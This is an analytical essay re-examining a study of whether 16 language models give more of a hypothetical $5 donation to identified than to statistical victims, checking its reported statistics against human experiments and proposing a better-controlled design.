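The statistical tests suggest that the main result comes from only about half of the 3,726 trials. To show that the effect differs between models, Raiyan reports F(15, 1823) = 16.65. The second number in the brackets is normally the number of trials minus the number of averages that the analysis estimates. Sixteen models and two types of victim make 32 averages, so the test used 1,855 trials. The published p-value, about two in a million, is also what a d of 0.223 would give in 1,855 trials. In 3,726 trials, it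 would be around one in a hundred billion.

The appendix's per-model results cover 1,823 answers (the match with the number in the F test is a coincidence). The remaining 32 probably came from the two base models. The appendix reports LLaMA 3 8B Base only at temperature 0, where it gave identified victims more than statistical victims, $3.75 against $3.00. In the main table, it gave identified victims only $1.40. Adding twenty answers of $0 for identified victims, and no readable answers for statistical victims, would lower the $3.75 to $1.40 and reproduce the published d of −0.70 and p of .123. Another 12 answers from LLaMA 3 70B Base, averaging $3.50, would explain that model's figures. These additions bring the total to 1,855 answers, with averages of $4.06 and $3.79.

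The main result is therefore an average over 1,855 answers, and the two sets of figures give different sizes for the effect. At temperature 0.7, the average gap across the separate model results is 39 cents, but the gap in the summary for the same temperature is 12 cents. If the 1,855 answers are part of the 3,726, the other half must average about $3 for both types of victim, with a gap of only a few cents. The published averages are not enough to determine which set better represents the experiment.

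### GPT 5.2 worked through

Some of the models' averages are multiples of 20 cents, which suggests that each text received the same answer on every run. The published d values allow a stricter test, for example with GPT 5.2 at temperature 0.7, which has the most negative d in Experiment 1 (−1.565). It gave identified victims $3.00 on average and statistical victims $4.00, with 50 answers for each.

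Suppose that the five identified-victim texts received $3 each, that the five statistical texts received $3, $3, $4, $5 and $5, and that each text received the same answer in all ten runs. The averages are then $3 and $4, which are correct. The identified answers don't vary. Four of the five statistical answers are one dollar from their average, so the squared distances add up to 4 for one run and 40 for ten. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 40/98, or $0.639, where 98 is the total number of answers minus two. Dividing the gap of −$1.00 by $0.639 gives −1.565, which matches the published figure to three decimal places.

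When each text is counted once, the squared distances add up to 4 and there are ten answers, so the pooled standard deviation is the square root of 4/8, or 71 cents. The standard error, roughly the size of gap to expect from chance differences between two sets of five texts, is 71 cents times the square root of 1/5 + 1/5, or 45 cents. The gap is about 2.2 times the standard error, so t is −2.2, and with ten texts the p-value is about .06. The same calculation with 100 independent answers gives a t of −7.8 and a p-value below one in a billion.

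The averages, d and t would all be the same if the identified-victim texts had received $2, $3, $3, $3 and $4 and the statistical ones $3, $4, $4, $4 and $5. But the p-value of .06 depends on the assumption that answers follow a bell curve, and a few whole-dollar amounts cannot. A permutation test avoids this assumption by counting how many of the 252 ways to split the ten amounts into two groups of five produce a gap of at least a dollar between the group averages, in either direction. There are 42 such splits for the first set of answers (a p-value of about .17) and 34 for the second (about .13). With either set, the evidence that GPT 5.2 favours statistical victims is weaker than the t-test's p-value implies.

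The method reproduces every d that the appendix gives for a single model, at both temperatures. This suggests that the ten answers to each text are identical, though that is still an inference from averages. Identical answers would be expected at temperature 0 but surprising at 0.7. Raiyan has made the code and processed data public, so anyone can check whether the answers are identical.

If they are, some of the findings about single models depend on the answers to one text. Claude Opus 4.6's figures are consistent with a model that gave $3 for every text except one about an identified victim, for which it gave $2 in all three runs at temperature 0. Raiyan considers this result consistent with the idea that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, taught the model to value fairness between victims. Granite 3.3 8B shows the opposite effect. It gave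 $5 for every text except one statistical text, for which it gave $3 in three runs, so it has a d of +0.30 and the same p-value as Claude Opus 4.6, .080.

Kimi K2.5, at the top of the table, has only 35 readable answers, where most models have 130. Its d of 1.56 is consistent with just seven distinct results, one fixed answer for each text at each temperature. At temperature 0, it gave $3, $3 and $5 for three identified-victim texts and $3 and $4 for two statistical texts. At temperature 0.7, only one text of each type had readable answers, and it gave $5 for the identified victim and $3 for the statistical victims.

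### The average, the single models and the three types

Across these 16 models and these texts, the average effect is probably positive and small. Seven of the ten experiments compare identified with statistical victims directly, and in all seven the average gap is positive at both temperatures. Experiments 2, 4 and 6 repeat the same basic comparison, with the participant persona, as a baseline for testing something else. Their gaps were 36, 16 and 17 cents, and that spread roughly indicates how precisely the study measures the effect.

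It is less certain that language models in general favour identified victims, because the sample for that question is 16 models, however often each one answered. If each model in the main table is given equal weight, the average gap is 30 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from −12 to +73 cents. Most of the uncertainty on the negative side comes from LLaMA 3 8B Base, which gave so few readable answers that Raiyan declines to classify it. Without this model, the average is 43 cents and the interval runs from 7 to 78. Leaving it out is reasonable, but a result that depends on whether one barely functioning model is included is not secure. The calculation also treats the models as unrelated, although several come from the same developer.

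The evidence about single models is weaker. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 have full sets of answers and favoured identified victims at both temperatures. That agreement is some evidence of an effect, but the same texts appear at both settings, so an unusually moving letter would shift both results in the same direction. When each text is counted once, the 13 models with full sets provide 26 comparisons, and only two reach the usual 5% threshold in a t-test: LLaMA 3 70B Instruct at temperature 0 (p of about .004) and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.7 (about .005). Chance alone would produce about one, and GPT-OSS-120B's result at temperature 0 was in the opposite direction.

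LLaMA 3 70B Instruct is therefore the best example of a model with the effect, and the only "hyper-empathic" model whose classification looks secure. Raiyan writes that models of this type consistently give identified victims the full $5, but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged less, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not in the group, averaged exactly $5.00. No model's classification as "rationally inverted" is secure. GPT 5.2 reversed direction, DeepSeek R1 showed no gap at temperature 0, and Claude Opus 4.6's result probably depends on one text. Both "safety-clamped" models gave $5 throughout, but despite the name, this may have nothing to do with safety training.

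### Later tests

Raiyan's website lists the study as under review, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the basic experiment, on these 16 models or their successors. It is therefore unknown how the newest models would divide the five dollars. The large differences between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two models from the same family, are a reason not to extrapolate from older versions.

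The most closely related later work is *FairFund-Bench* (2026), in which models rate, rank and divide money between requests for aid. It tests which applicants a model treats as deserving, not whether naming a victim helps, but it shows how much dollar amounts can depend on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, the median model's gap between applicants whose hardship had structural causes and those who had caused their own was $165. The gap rose to $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most, and to $381 when it asked who most deserved support. The models' ranking changed less, with rank correlations of .67 to .86 between the neutral prompt and the other two. *FairFund-Bench* therefore presents its dollar amounts as specific to one prompt and its ranking as more reliable. The 27 cents found in Experiment 1 should be treated with the same caution, and that experiment's ranking has not yet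 been shown to be as stable.

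## Which parts of a description change the amount given

The 27-cent gap in Experiment 1 could come from any of the differences between Rokia's letter and the famine letter. Three later experiments by Raiyan used the same 16 models and $5.00 but changed fewer things at a time.

### From "a child" to a life story

Experiment 9 is about a single sick child and adds details in a fixed order. In the plainest text, a child at a medical center in sub-Saharan Africa is in danger from malnutrition and a treatable illness and may die without funding. In the next four texts, the child is "a 7-year-old child", "a 7-year-old girl", "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl" and "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali". The sixth text is a short biography of Rokia, who has large brown eyes, used to love playing with her younger brother, helped her mother carry water from the well and now weighs 28 pounds.

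The average gift rose by 38 cents when the text added an age, fell to $3.27 as gender, name and place were added, and recovered to $3.62 with the life story. If identification itself raised giving, the average should have risen with each added detail. A straight line through the six levels explains only 0.02% of the variation in the 6,148 answers. The other four averages can be estimated from this nearly flat line and the overall average of $3.46, assuming that each level had about the same number of answers and that, as Raiyan describes, no detail between the age and the story raised the average.

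| Details about the child | Average gift |
|---|---|
| None | about $3.27 to $3.39 |
| Age | about $3.65 to $3.77 |
| Age, gender | about $3.36 to $3.60 |
| Age, gender, name | about $3.27 to $3.45 |
| Age, gender, name, place | $3.27 |
| Full life story | $3.62 |

The study comes closest to testing a name by itself when it compares "a 7-year-old girl" with "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl", and the name did not raise giving. Rokia received no more than the anonymous child even when the description gave her name, age, gender and home town. Those details make her an identified victim in the usual sense, so this comparison shows no identifiable-victim effect. The effect appears only when the models read her life story, and even then she received no more than a child described only by age.

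Adding the age also does more than identify the child. It tells the donor that the child is young, and a seven-year-old may seem more helpless than a child who could be fifteen. Raiyan acknowledges that age and gender may both signal vulnerability. The starting description is also uncertain, because it is "a child" in the appendix but "a person in need" in the methods section. If the models were given the second version, the 38 cents also include the difference between a child and a person of any age. Kogut and Ritov's students, by contrast, gave less to a single child when the description included an age and no other details.

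The life story has a similar problem. It includes Rokia's weight, which is evidence of how ill she is, so some of the 35 cents it added may be a response to greater need.

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The number of answers is consistent with about 30 texts, five at each level, and 13 runs per model. The averages in Experiment 1 suggest that each model gave the same answer whenever it read the same text at the same temperature. If so, the standard error of the difference between two levels is about 12 cents. The changes of 38 and 35 cents are about three times as large. Giving fell by at most about 25 cents after the name was added, which is weak evidence that names reduce giving, and a name could still increase it slightly.

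### Why more details might lower the gift

Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes without a story makes the child seem like a database entry, and that only a story makes the child seem like a person again. Raiyan proposed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and Experiment 9 did not measure anything that could confirm it.

Details may also lower gifts because of what they reveal. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered replication of the sick-child experiment, found that Americans offered less to Russian children with names, ages and photographs than to children with no details (d = 0.19). A name and a home town could likewise make Rokia seem more distant to an American donor. But this can't explain much of the dip, because even the plainest text places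 the child in sub-Saharan Africa.

The fixed order makes these explanations hard to separate. Experiment 9 adds the name only after the age and gender, so it can't show whether a name would increase the amount given to a child of unknown age. Studies of the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, avoid this problem. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) varied nine factors across 10,000 dilemmas, including the age, gender and number of the people at risk. It then estimated how much changing each factor alone altered the probability of a choice. Applying this method to Rokia's description would require 16 texts, one for each combination of including or leaving out her age, gender, name and place. Raiyan recommends that future studies separate identification from vulnerability.

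When Moche and colleagues ran a shorter version of this experiment on people, neither a child's picture nor the added description of Laura reliably changed their hypothetical gifts. The models respond to a name much as these donors did, but they respond differently to a story.

### One child or eight

Experiment 8 presented either one sick child or eight, at four levels of detail. These are the average gifts at the two extremes:

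| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full life stories | $3.59 | $3.59 |
| Increase | $0.26 | $0.46 |
| Cohen's d | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The models gave more when the children were identified, whether there was one child or eight, and the increase was larger for the group of eight. This is the reverse of the singularity effect that Kogut and Ritov found in people, who gave more in response to identification only when there was a single victim.

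The evidence against a singularity effect in these models is stronger than the evidence for a true reversal. The reversal rests on the 20-cent difference between the two increases. That difference has a p-value of about .005 if all the answers are independent, but roughly .26 if repeated runs of one text at one temperature add no information. A test that compared each model with itself would be more sensitive.

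The group texts also contain far more personal detail. Moussa has a wide smile and used to play football, Ibrahim helped his father tend goats, Fatou loves to sing, and five other children have similar descriptions. A model that gives more when it reads more personal detail would increase its gift more for the group, whether or not it favors groups.

With full life stories, the models gave an average of $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight, which Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". Whether this is neglect depends on the cost of treatment. In the human replication by Majumder and colleagues, $500,000 would save either one child or all eight. A dollar given to the group therefore did eight times as much good, yet people offered about the same amount to each. Majumder and colleagues suggest that this may be peculiar, because larger problems should receive more resources.

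Experiment 8 gives no price for treatment. Treating eight children would normally cost more than treating one, so $5 might buy about the same amount of care in either case, and equal gifts would then be reasonable. When given no details about the children, however, the models gave 20 cents less to eight than to one, which is harder to justify.

### From one victim to three million

Experiment 7 used hunger again and increased the number of victims from 1 to 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 3,000,000. Each number appeared in a plain text and in one with added context, such as comparing 100,000 children to a full football stadium. The average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million.

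Raiyan fitted a linear and a logarithmic curve to the 2,492 answers, and the logarithmic one fits better. It explains 6.0% of the variation in gifts (R squared = .060), compared with 2.0% for the linear curve. In the logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in victims changes the gift by the same amount, so going from 1 to 10 victims has the same effect as going from 100 to 1,000. The published figures imply that the gift falls by about 11 cents with each tenfold increase. The linear curve predicts practically the same gift for one victim as for 1,000, because each additional victim changes the gift by the same tiny amount.

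The number of victims explained only 6% of the variation (R squared = .06), and much of the rest probably comes from differences in how generous the models are overall. The effect is still not trivial, since the difference between one victim and three million corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.0. The curve fits some models much better than others. The number of victims explained a third of the variation for LLaMA 3 70B but none for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B.

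The published figures are also not quite consistent. Three million is so much larger than the other numbers of victims that the linear fit is almost a comparison between gifts at that number and gifts at all the others. With an average gift of $2.38 for three million victims and $2.86 overall, the linear fit should explain nearly 5% of the variation, but Raiyan reports 2%. An average of about $2.55 for three million victims would be consistent with the 2%. The $2.38 may come only from the plain texts, in which case the average across all the texts would be higher, because the added context raised gifts at the largest numbers. If so, the fall across all the texts would be about 75 cents instead of 91.

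In the plain version, the single victim is "a child named Amara, aged 6", so the change from one victim to ten also removes a name and an age. The age alone added 38 cents in Experiment 9, so much of the fall may not be due to the number of victims. Only the steps from 10 to three million avoid this problem. Each of the 12 combinations of number and version also seems to have had just one text, so the wording of a single sentence could have affected any of the averages.

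### Should the gift grow with the number of victims?

Raiyan expects a rational donor to give more as the number of victims rises, ideally in proportion. No model could have given in proportion in this experiment, because the scale stops at $5 and a donor who gave one cent for one victim would have to give $30,000 for three million.

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues write in *Compassion Fade* (2014) that in a rational world, efforts to prevent harm would grow in proportion to the threat. That rule is sensible for a government or for all donors together, but it doesn't imply that each donor should give more when more people are in need, because five dollars might feed one child for the same number of days whether ten children are hungry or three million.

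Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) offer the better standard for a small gift in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. They argue that the value of saving lives should depend on how many people an intervention saves, regardless of how many others remain in danger. In their first experiment, 54 students compared government programs, including two that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students favored the program for the smaller camp, although most understood that both would save the same number. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, comparing it to how a small added weight is easier to notice in a light load than in a heavy one.

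By this standard, models in Experiment 7 should give the same amount whatever the number, as long as the gift does the same good at every level. The two models that ignored the number, which Raiyan describes as showing "total scale neglect", may have been the most consistent. The models whose gifts fell did respond to the number, but in a direction that neither standard supports. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* likewise argues that knowing about people who can't be helped should not discourage anyone from helping those who can.

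A donor could defend the fall by arguing that a small gift is less likely to make a difference in a huge crisis. Västfjäll and colleagues found some sign of this belief among 208 Swedish students. Those who read about both Rokia and Moussa thought their gift slightly less likely to make a real difference than those who read about only one of them (4.1 against 4.4 on a five-point scale). Students who read about both also offered less (26.3 kronor against 37.7), but the difference in belief did not explain the difference in gifts. Experiment 7 did not ask the models what they thought a gift would achieve.

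It is also uncertain whether people give less weight to a life when more lives are at risk. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues with 4,799 participants in all. Both replications of the second experiment found numbing, but all three replications of the first, with the two refugee camps, found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion. We therefore can't simply attribute the falling gifts in Experiment 7 to models copying a well-established human habit.

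Models can also value larger numbers more highly when the number refers to what they are choosing. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred how much models value different quantities of goods, including human lives, and fitted a logarithmic curve to each good. On a rising logarithmic curve, more lives are worth more in total, but each additional life adds less. The curve in Experiment 7 is also logarithmic but slopes downward, and its number refers to people in need, not people saved.

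The format of the question may also matter. In Experiment 7, a model sees one number at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They fitted a power curve to the ratings. An exponent of 1 means the rating grows in proportion to the sum, and an exponent near 0 means it hardly grows. When nine instruction-tuned models judged each sum alone, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. When Kimi K2.5, which Raiyan also tested, judged all the sums together, its exponents were 0.96 for gains and 0.87 for losses.

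These were ratings of money, so they may not carry over to donations for people in danger. They do suggest that a model that responds weakly to size in separate prompts may still be able to take size into account. But using separate prompts should only flatten the response, so it doesn't explain the fall in Experiment 7. A clearer test would replace Amara with "one child" and tell the model what $5 buys. If the gift fed one child for a week at every level, any remaining fall would be a response to the number of people the gift couldn't reach.

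## Whether the effect survives controlled wording

Raiyan took Rokia's letter and the famine letter almost unchanged from the human experiment. The letters differ in at least seven respects, whereas the prompts in a matched pair differ in only one.

| | Rokia's letter | Famine letter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | One | About 21 million |
| Age | Seven | Three million children, others of unknown age |
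| Sex and country | A girl in Mali | Both sexes, in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia |
| Need | Poverty and a threat of hunger or starvation | Food shortages, flight from home, immediate need of food |
| Effect of a gift | Changes her life, helps to provide food, schooling and medical care | None given |
| Appeal to the donor | "your support", "other caring sponsors" | None |
| Length | 85 words | 64 words |

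The effect of the gift is probably the most important of these. A donor who reads the famine letter knows only from the prompt's introduction that the money will help relieve a food crisis. Five dollars divided among 21 million people is about a forty-thousandth of a cent each. A model that ignored identity and gave more where its money seemed to achieve more would therefore give more to Rokia. Both versions of the prompt also end by telling the model that it now knows how its donation will be used, although only Rokia's letter contains that information.

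Other differences could also increase donations to Rokia. A model may give more to children than to adults, more to one victim than to millions, or more after reading a longer text. The phrase "other caring sponsors" also implies that a decent reader would donate.

Some differences work against Rokia. She faces only a threat of hunger, while 11 million Ethiopians need food immediately. The introduction promises help for Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but Rokia lives in Mali, and Moussa, one of the four children who replace her in other versions, lives in Niger. Both countries are in West Africa, and a model that detected the contradiction might give less. The 27-cent gap in Experiment 1 reflects all these influences, so matched wording could make it smaller or larger.

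### What a gift achieves

People's belief that a gift will do some good predicts their giving separately from their feelings for the victim. In *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) asked 168 people in Bonn how much they would hypothetically give to one or five hungry African children. Only some participants saw the children's names and photographs. In every case, the children belonged to a group of 100 in the same danger, and the money would be used in the same way. Participants then rated their sympathy, the coherence of their mental picture of the children, and how much a donation would improve the children's lives.

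Participants who thought their donation would do more good gave more. An expected-benefit rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a gift about a third of a standard deviation larger (.34), and the association for sympathy was similar (.29). Names and photographs made participants' mental picture more coherent, which went with more sympathy. But they hardly changed the expected benefit, which averaged 4.10 out of 7 for a single identified child and 4.02 for a single unidentified one. Identification and expected benefit are therefore separate influences, and the Rokia and famine letters differ in both.

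A second study by Dickert and colleagues, with 168 people in Oregon and real money, gives less support to the identifiable-victim effect. A single identified child received $2.76 on average, and a single unidentified child received $3.26. Expected benefit again predicted gifts, though less strongly (.17). These are correlations, and people who have already decided to give may rate their gift as more useful.

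Language models also respond to a stated benefit. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule for a good cause. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. A second version adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, and another adds the hostages' terrified screams. Such additions made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

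On average, the stated benefit moved the models more than the emotional wording did. For the 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas, the emotional wording had the larger effect, with a shift of 10.5 points compared with 8.3 for the benefit. If this difference holds for donations, which nobody seems to have tested, the promise that a gift will change Rokia's life may matter more to models than to people.

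The additions also made the dilemmas longer, from 36 words on average to 46 with the benefit and 49 with the emotional wording. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge they had no control condition with irrelevant text. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the models' choices also shifted when the strangers in a dilemma became the reader's own family, a change that added only about 1.5 words.

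### A described child against population statistics

Experiment 10 produced the largest average effects in Raiyan's study. The identified victims were three seriously ill seven-year-old girls: Emily from Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova and Rokia from Mali. The statistical texts gave figures for poverty and illness among children in the same regions.

| Region | Described girl | Statistics | Gap | Cohen's d |
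|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachia | $4.08 | $2.88 | $1.20 | 1.26 |
| Moldova | about $3.89 | $2.86 | about $1.03 | 1.14 |
| Mali and its neighbours | $3.80 | $2.80 | $1.00 | 0.99 |

Katya's average is estimated from the published averages for all identified victims. Whether the prompt describes a girl or gives statistics accounts for about 24% of the variation in gifts once other factors are set aside, compared with 6% in the first Rokia experiment with people.

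These texts are even less alike than the two hunger letters. The prompt asks for money "to help with the medical treatment described below", but the statistical texts describe no treatment and mention no clinic, fund or programme. The text about 500,000 West African children without adequate medical care doesn't identify who would receive the money or what it would pay for, so even a donor with no preference for identified victims could sensibly give less.

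In the hunger letters of Experiments 4 and 6, without any special instructions, the models gave $2.78 and $2.83 to statistical victims of famine, almost exactly what they gave after reading the statistics about Mali. They gave $2.94 and $3.00 to the identified hungry child, and $3.80 to the sick Rokia. The gap between identified and statistical victims was therefore about 16 cents for the hungry child and about a dollar for Rokia. Both prompts gave the child's name, age, sex and country, but the medical story added a short biography and the danger to Rokia's life. The introductions to the prompts also differed, but a name and an age can hardly explain why one gap is six times the other.

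### Emily, Katya and Rokia

In Experiment 10, Raiyan tested whether models favour victims who are culturally closer to a presumed American donor, and found a small preference for them. The models gave Emily 28 cents more than Rokia (d = 0.30), while their donations to American and West African statistical victims differed by 8 cents. Cultural distance accounted for 0.6% of the variation.

Much of this difference comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave Emily $4.53 and Rokia $2.76. If all 16 models count equally, it contributes 11 of the 28 cents, and the average difference for the other 15 is about 18 cents. The further-trained LLaMA 3 models gave $5.00 regardless of the victim's origin. Raiyan treats this as partial evidence that training has evened out cultural preferences, but a ceiling effect could equally be hiding a preference for Emily.

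The girls' stories differ in more than nationality. Emily weighs 35 pounds, Katya 30 and Rokia 28, so Rokia seems to need help most. But only Emily's and Katya's stories mention that the family can't afford treatment, which may make a donation seem more useful. Differences like these could create or hide a 28-cent effect.

### The same illness with and without a story

Experiment 8 allows a closer comparison, because the unnamed child and the child with a life story have the same illness and need the same kind of care. The gift was $3.33 for the unnamed child and $3.59 for the child with a life story, a gap of 26 cents (d = 0.25). That is about a quarter of the one-dollar gap in Experiment 10, which used population statistics instead of an unnamed child.

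The dollar can be divided as follows:

| Change in the text | Average gift | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| From West African statistics to an unnamed sick child | $2.80 to $3.33 | $0.53 |
| From the unnamed child to a child with a life story | $3.33 to $3.59 | $0.26 |
| From the stories in Experiment 8 to Rokia's story in Experiment 10 | $3.59 to $3.80 | $0.21 |

More than half of the gap appears before the donor learns anything personal about the child. The last 21 cents of the gap cannot come from identifying a victim, because both texts tell a named child's life story. Experiment 8 featured eight different children, whereas the Mali story in Experiment 10 is about Rokia. The closing sentences also differ slightly.

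Those 21 cents make the estimate of a quarter uncertain. The estimate is right if the conditions of Experiment 10 would have raised gifts to an unnamed child by the same amount. If they would have raised only gifts to the child with a story, 47 cents of the dollar would remain, or nearly half. The 26-cent figure is also uncertain. If repeated runs of one text at one temperature add no information, its standard error is about 12 cents, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 49 cents.

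Even this smaller gap is not purely an effect of identification. In Experiment 8, Rokia's life story has 92 words and the text about the unnamed child has 43. The name alone did not raise gifts in Experiment 9, so the 26-cent gap more likely comes from the story or its extra evidence of need.

### What paraphrases can remove

Raiyan used five versions of each letter in Experiment 1, which reduces the influence of some incidental wording but doesn't remove the differences between the two letters. Suppose the promise to change a child's life adds 20 cents to a gift. Paraphrasing keeps that promise in Rokia's letter and doesn't add it to the famine letter, so the estimated gap includes the 20 cents however many versions are averaged. More paraphrases make the estimate more precise, but it still measures the gap between two kinds of appeal.

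Only the famine letter was paraphrased. The versions of Rokia's letter change the child's name, age and country, but the appendix describes no other changes to the text. The results for identified victims therefore average over these details but may still depend on the wording of one letter.

Deleting details from a text to create a matched pair can also remove relevant facts. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias in emergency medicine, included a "blind" condition that omitted the patient's name, age and sex. *EQUITRIAGE* notes that age is clinically relevant, so the deletion could change a correct judgment as well as a biased one. A charity appeal for a child has the same problem, so a fair comparison has to state the child's age and sex in both versions.

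### Irrelevant stories

Text that has no bearing on a decision can still change a model's answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral dilemmas, separated by the word "Later". Ten stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), ten were neutral (getting ready for work) and ten were unpleasant (a foul smell). Some dilemmas had an obvious right answer, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim.

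In those obvious cases, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average, compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop for any of the four models was just over 10 points. For Llama, even pleasant and neutral stories reduced moral choices, so much of the apparent reaction to unpleasant content was a reaction to having any extra story in the prompt. Experiment 8 has no neutral story as a control. It compares a life story with a much shorter text, so it can't show whether the models responded to the content of Rokia's story or to its 49 extra words.

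Distractions may affect larger models less. Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed mostly insignificant shifts when it judged other people's behaviour.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic about eight large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Raiyan also tested. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Some versions of each case came with the stories from Shaw and colleagues, others with irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. These additions often changed the number of features a model listed but hardly affected their content. Lists for the same case with and without the additions averaged between .80 and .86 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, compared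 with .57 to .69 for lists from unrelated cases.

This is good evidence that large models can still recognise what matters when a prompt contains distractions. It is weaker evidence about donations, because a model can recognise a consideration without always giving it the same weight. It could list hunger, poverty and danger to life for both the named and the unnamed child and still give one of them a dollar more. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model would appear perfectly stable if it always produced the same generic list.

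### What a name adds

A name can suggest a person's gender, age and race as well as identify them. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested which of two names models choose in various sentences. The order of the names had the largest influence, followed by the gender and age they suggested, then popularity and race. The length of a name in tokens, the pieces a model divides text into, did not matter. If "Rokia" received more than "a child", the cause could be a preference for girls or for names that sound young.

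An individual name can also affect ratings separately from the race and sex it signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex. Gemma3 gave one white man, Greg Baker, an average severity rating of 7.67, while every other name, including the second white man's, averaged between 7.73 and 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name, gemma3 would have appeared to rate every minority patient's pain as more severe.

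A null result can also depend on the choice of name. The printed descriptions in Experiment 9 name only Rokia, although the appendix lists eight children for Experiments 8 to 10. If the experiment used only her, the lack of an effect could be specific to the name "Rokia", and another name might have raised gifts.

### A victim already chosen

Small and Loewenstein avoided the problem of names by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen, either by chance or by a charity. This is the purest test of identification in humans because it adds no information about the victim.

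In the laboratory version, students with $10 could share it with students who had lost theirs. They gave an average of $3.42 if they had already drawn the other person's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it (p = .02). Cohen's d, calculated from the standard deviations, is about 0.59. Almost the same share of students gave something in both conditions, but 46% gave at least half of their money when they had already drawn the number, compared with 19% when they had not.

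The field version used a letter from Habitat for Humanity with short anonymous descriptions of four families, including a single father who worked as a painter and a single mother of four in a house with a leaky roof. The 234 participants had each just earned $5 and could donate from it. They gave an average of $2.93 if they read that the charity had already chosen one of the families and $2.33 if they read that it would choose one (p = .05, Cohen's d of about 0.26).

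The change of tense might still have led donors to think that a charity that had already chosen a family was more likely to build the house, or that the chosen family was needier. Small and Loewenstein asked another 42 students about both points. The two versions received almost identical ratings: 5.8 and 5.7 out of 7 for the likelihood that the money would help build a home, and 5.7 and 5.6 for the family's need. But with only 21 students per version, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

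The evidence for the effect is also modest. In the laboratory, all ten students in each session were in the same condition, so their gifts were not fully independent, and the p-value does not account for this. Both effects are much larger than the average of about 0.10 in later studies of people, and small early studies often overestimate effects.

None of Raiyan's ten experiments includes a version of this test, although it would be easy to run. The same model could read both letters, which would differ only in the words "has already decided" and "will decide". If the model gave more to the family already chosen, neither a name nor a moving story could explain the difference.

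### A test that separates the explanations

A better experiment would vary the name, the story, the number of victims and the stated impact independently. With two settings for each, every appeal would have 16 versions.

| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Rokia, a seven-year-old girl" | "a seven-year-old girl" |
| Story | Two sentences about her family and favourite game | Two equally long sentences about the clinic's building |
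| Number | One child | Eight children |
| Stated impact | "Each dollar feeds one child for two days" | An equally long sentence about the clinic's opening hours |

Everything else stays the same, including the illness, the country and the children's ages and sex. The story doesn't include body weight or other evidence of need. The eight children share one story, so a larger group doesn't get a longer biography. Where the appeal states the impact, a dollar does the same amount of good for one child as for eight.

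The experiment should rotate names, as *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) does by drawing each person's name at random from a fixed list for that person's race and gender. Here, an experimenter could use ten girls' and ten boys' names from each country. The unnamed versions also give the sex and country, so the name would add little other information about the person.

The question must also stay the same across conditions. In *FairFund-Bench*, adding a criterion such as need or merit to the prompt raised the extra amount the median model gave applicants with a redemption story from $100 to more than $430. Letting models divide $100 in whole dollars, instead of choosing one of six amounts, could reduce ceiling effects.

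Forty appeals, each in 16 versions, would make 640 prompts. Three more versions of each appeal would help with interpreting the results and bring the total to 760. One is a short version with neither a story nor irrelevant sentences, which would show whether length alone raises gifts. The other two don't tell the donor which child the gift will help. In one, the clinic has already chosen the child, and in the other, it has yet to choose.

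GPT 5.2's gifts varied between texts with a standard deviation of about 71 cents, which gives a rough idea of the precision. If two versions of an appeal varied independently by this much, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about a dollar. The 40 appeals contain 320 pairs that differ only in the name. On the original $5 scale, the standard error for the effect of a name in one model would be about 6 cents if all the pairs were independent, and 16 cents if the eight pairs from each appeal all showed the same difference. In Experiment 1, with five texts of each type, it was 45 cents.

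The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Identification itself | Names raise gifts with or without a story, and a child already chosen receives more than one yet to be chosen |
| Singularity effect | Names raise gifts to one child but not to eight |
| Response to a story | Stories raise gifts with or without names, and names alone change nothing |
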